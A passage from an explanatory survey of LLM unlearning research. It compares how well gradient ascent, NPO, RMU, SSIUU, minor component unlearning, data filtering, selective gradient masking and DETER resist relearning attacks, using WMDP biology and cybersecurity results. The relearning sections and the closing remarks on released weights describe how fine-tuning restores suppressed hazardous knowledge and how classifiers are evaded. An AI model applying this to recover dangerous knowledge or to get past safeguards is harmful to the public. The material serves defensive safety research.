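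| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, part of forget set | Llama 3.2 3B, unrelated data | Qwen 2.5 3B, part of forget set | Qwen 2.5 3B, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

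Each question had three options, so a model that had forgotten the answers and guessed afresh after retraining could get a third of them right. Scores below about 33 per cent therefore don't show that knowledge came back. Most of the results on unrelated data are in this range. The high scores for gradient ascent are above it, and 63.6 per cent after harmless instruction training is alarming.

NPO looks the most robust of the older methods here, but its score on Qwen rose to 47.9 after retraining on 30 per cent of the forget set. It collapsed on TOFU, so the team left it out. DPO had beaten gradient ascent on Llama but did far worse on TOFU. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised DPO's word overlap with the true answers from 19.6 to 87.4, close to the 90.4 before unlearning, while gradient ascent rose only to 48.7. Some of the recovered overlap probably reflects the form of the answers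 rather than the facts.

SSIUU, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

λ × sum of ‖A_previous − A_current‖

The sum runs over neurons with negative contributions and compares each training step with the one before. This discourages the model from strengthening neurons that suppress the content, so the loss has to fall by weakening those that support it. Of the methods in the table, SSIUU allowed the least content to be recovered, while accuracy on retained facts fell from 89.2 per cent before unlearning to 84.7 per cent. Removal was still incomplete, as word overlap on TOFU rose from 17.8 to 31.8 after retraining.

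### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attribute the quick return of knowledge to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. Principal component analysis sorts these directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest.

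The team found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 per cent of the shift there. Texts on related subjects share these components, so retraining on some of the forgotten facts also restores the activations for others. In a linear approximation, T steps of retraining reverse this share of the change along a component with variance σ²:

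share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions v_k, including the mean activation, before computing the loss:

P(h) = h − sum over k of (h · v_k) v_k

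MCU works with losses on activations, such as RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions. MCU was also combined with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradient. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions in Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on one group of facts and tests it on another.

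| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

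Gradient ascent and NPO, both combined with training on retained text, had reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Retraining restored essentially all of the lost accuracy. The biology scores ended above the original model's, perhaps because retraining also taught the question format, a benefit the original model didn't have when it was scored. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies against using the two objectives to remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

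The bottom row is equally strong evidence that fine-tuning a finished model need not be so shallow. Accuracy stayed close to guessing after retraining, and the model still scored about 64.6 per cent on MMLU, against 65.1 before. MCU's contribution is less clear. It hardly helped when added to RMU alone, and most of the gain came from CIR. At matched levels of initial forgetting, MCU lowered the retrained score from 38.9 to 32.6 on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 on biology. But replacing MCU with SAM, an existing optimisation technique that seeks flatter regions of the loss, gave 28.5 on cybersecurity, better than MCU's 31.6.

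Xiao and colleagues did not build a version for losses on the output. Their theory predicts that such losses have the same concentration in dominant components, which fits the results for gradient ascent and NPO. For lasting removal, a developer may not be able to act only on the probability of the text, although doing so is convenient.

### Intervening during pretraining

Data filtering removes refused material from the corpus before the model can learn it. Its weakness is inaccurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was relevant, and using it removed more than 8 per cent of the training data.

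An alternative, selective gradient masking, tolerates missed labels. It reserves a small part of each layer for the refused subject, and text labelled as refused updates only that part. The model processes text confidently labelled as acceptable with the reserved part switched off, while text without a clear label updates the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Refused text that the labels missed still tends to update the reserved part, because the model already uses it for that subject. In a test of removing Spanish from a bilingual model, training on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left the model with only as much knowledge of Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would.

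In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned each version on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 |
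| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

Masking matched the strict filter without discarding the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

Rathi and Radford used a finer filter, removing medical words and phrases from documents and keeping the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing the token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

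In this study, models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same refusal training, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. This is evidence against one objection to filtering, that a model has to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. Models trained on filtered documents did poorly because they refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

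In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used gradient ascent at a different stage, during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained on the rest, taking one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The next table shows how many tokens of medical papers models with about 1 billion parameters needed to reach an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

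| Method | Tokens (millions) | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent (DETER) | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The advantage over filtering grew from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at 1 billion. Loss on general text was almost the same as without filtering, but the model got worse at biology questions.

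Gradient ascent badly damages models that are already trained, so its success here is surprising. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining between the ascent steps keeps reinforcing useful predictions, much as a retain term does, but with the whole remaining corpus. At the smallest model size, gradient ascent gave a better trade-off than six other losses, including a version that stops lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely. The comparison did not include NPO, DPO or binary classification.

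The token counts also show a problem with relearning speed as a measure. A billion-parameter model with a fifth of its corpus removed needed only 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005 per cent of its pretraining, to match the unfiltered model's loss. That is far too little text to teach medicine. Part of the loss must reflect familiarity with how medical papers read, which a model can regain without regaining many facts. Deeb and Roger complained that a baseline for this was missing, and without one, ratios within a study are more trustworthy than any absolute count.

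All three pretraining studies used RMU to represent unlearning after pretraining, so their comparisons are only indirect evidence of how gradient ascent, NPO, DPO or classification would affect a finished model. The relearning results above give no firm reason to expect these objectives to do better than RMU. Relearning reversed more of the unlearning from gradient ascent and NPO than from RMU on the WMDP questions, though NPO resisted it better than RMU on the celebrity facts. The pretraining experiments also used small models, with biology or medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

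### Served models and released weights

Suppression can be enough when users reach a model only through an interface, where they can send prompts but can't retrain the model or read its activations. Knowledge in the middle layers then matters only if some prompt brings it out. The developer can also add classifiers that check prompts and replies, and can repair leaks as they are found. This may be all a company needs to stop its chatbot from reciting song lyrics. It is a weaker defence against determined misuse, since Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways around such classifiers too that take little effort.

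If a service lets customers fine-tune the model, they could undo the unlearning without meaning to. The Qwen model that regained so many facts after gradient ascent was fine-tuned only on harmless instructions. A developer who offers fine-tuning should repeat the forgetting tests on the fine-tuned model.

Suppressing dangerous knowledge is not enough once a developer releases the weights, because anyone can retrain the model and the developer can't recall it. Keeping the material out of pretraining makes it harder to restore, but not impossible. Every method in the DETER study eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss, and even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount of text. Shilov and colleagues add that users may still be able to supply the missing information in a prompt.

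Filtering also doesn't help someone who already has a pretrained model and can't afford to train another. It doesn't help with most requests to erase personal data either, because they arrive after training. If such a request requires removing the information from the weights, suppressing it in the model's outputs isn't enough, however reliably the model refuses.
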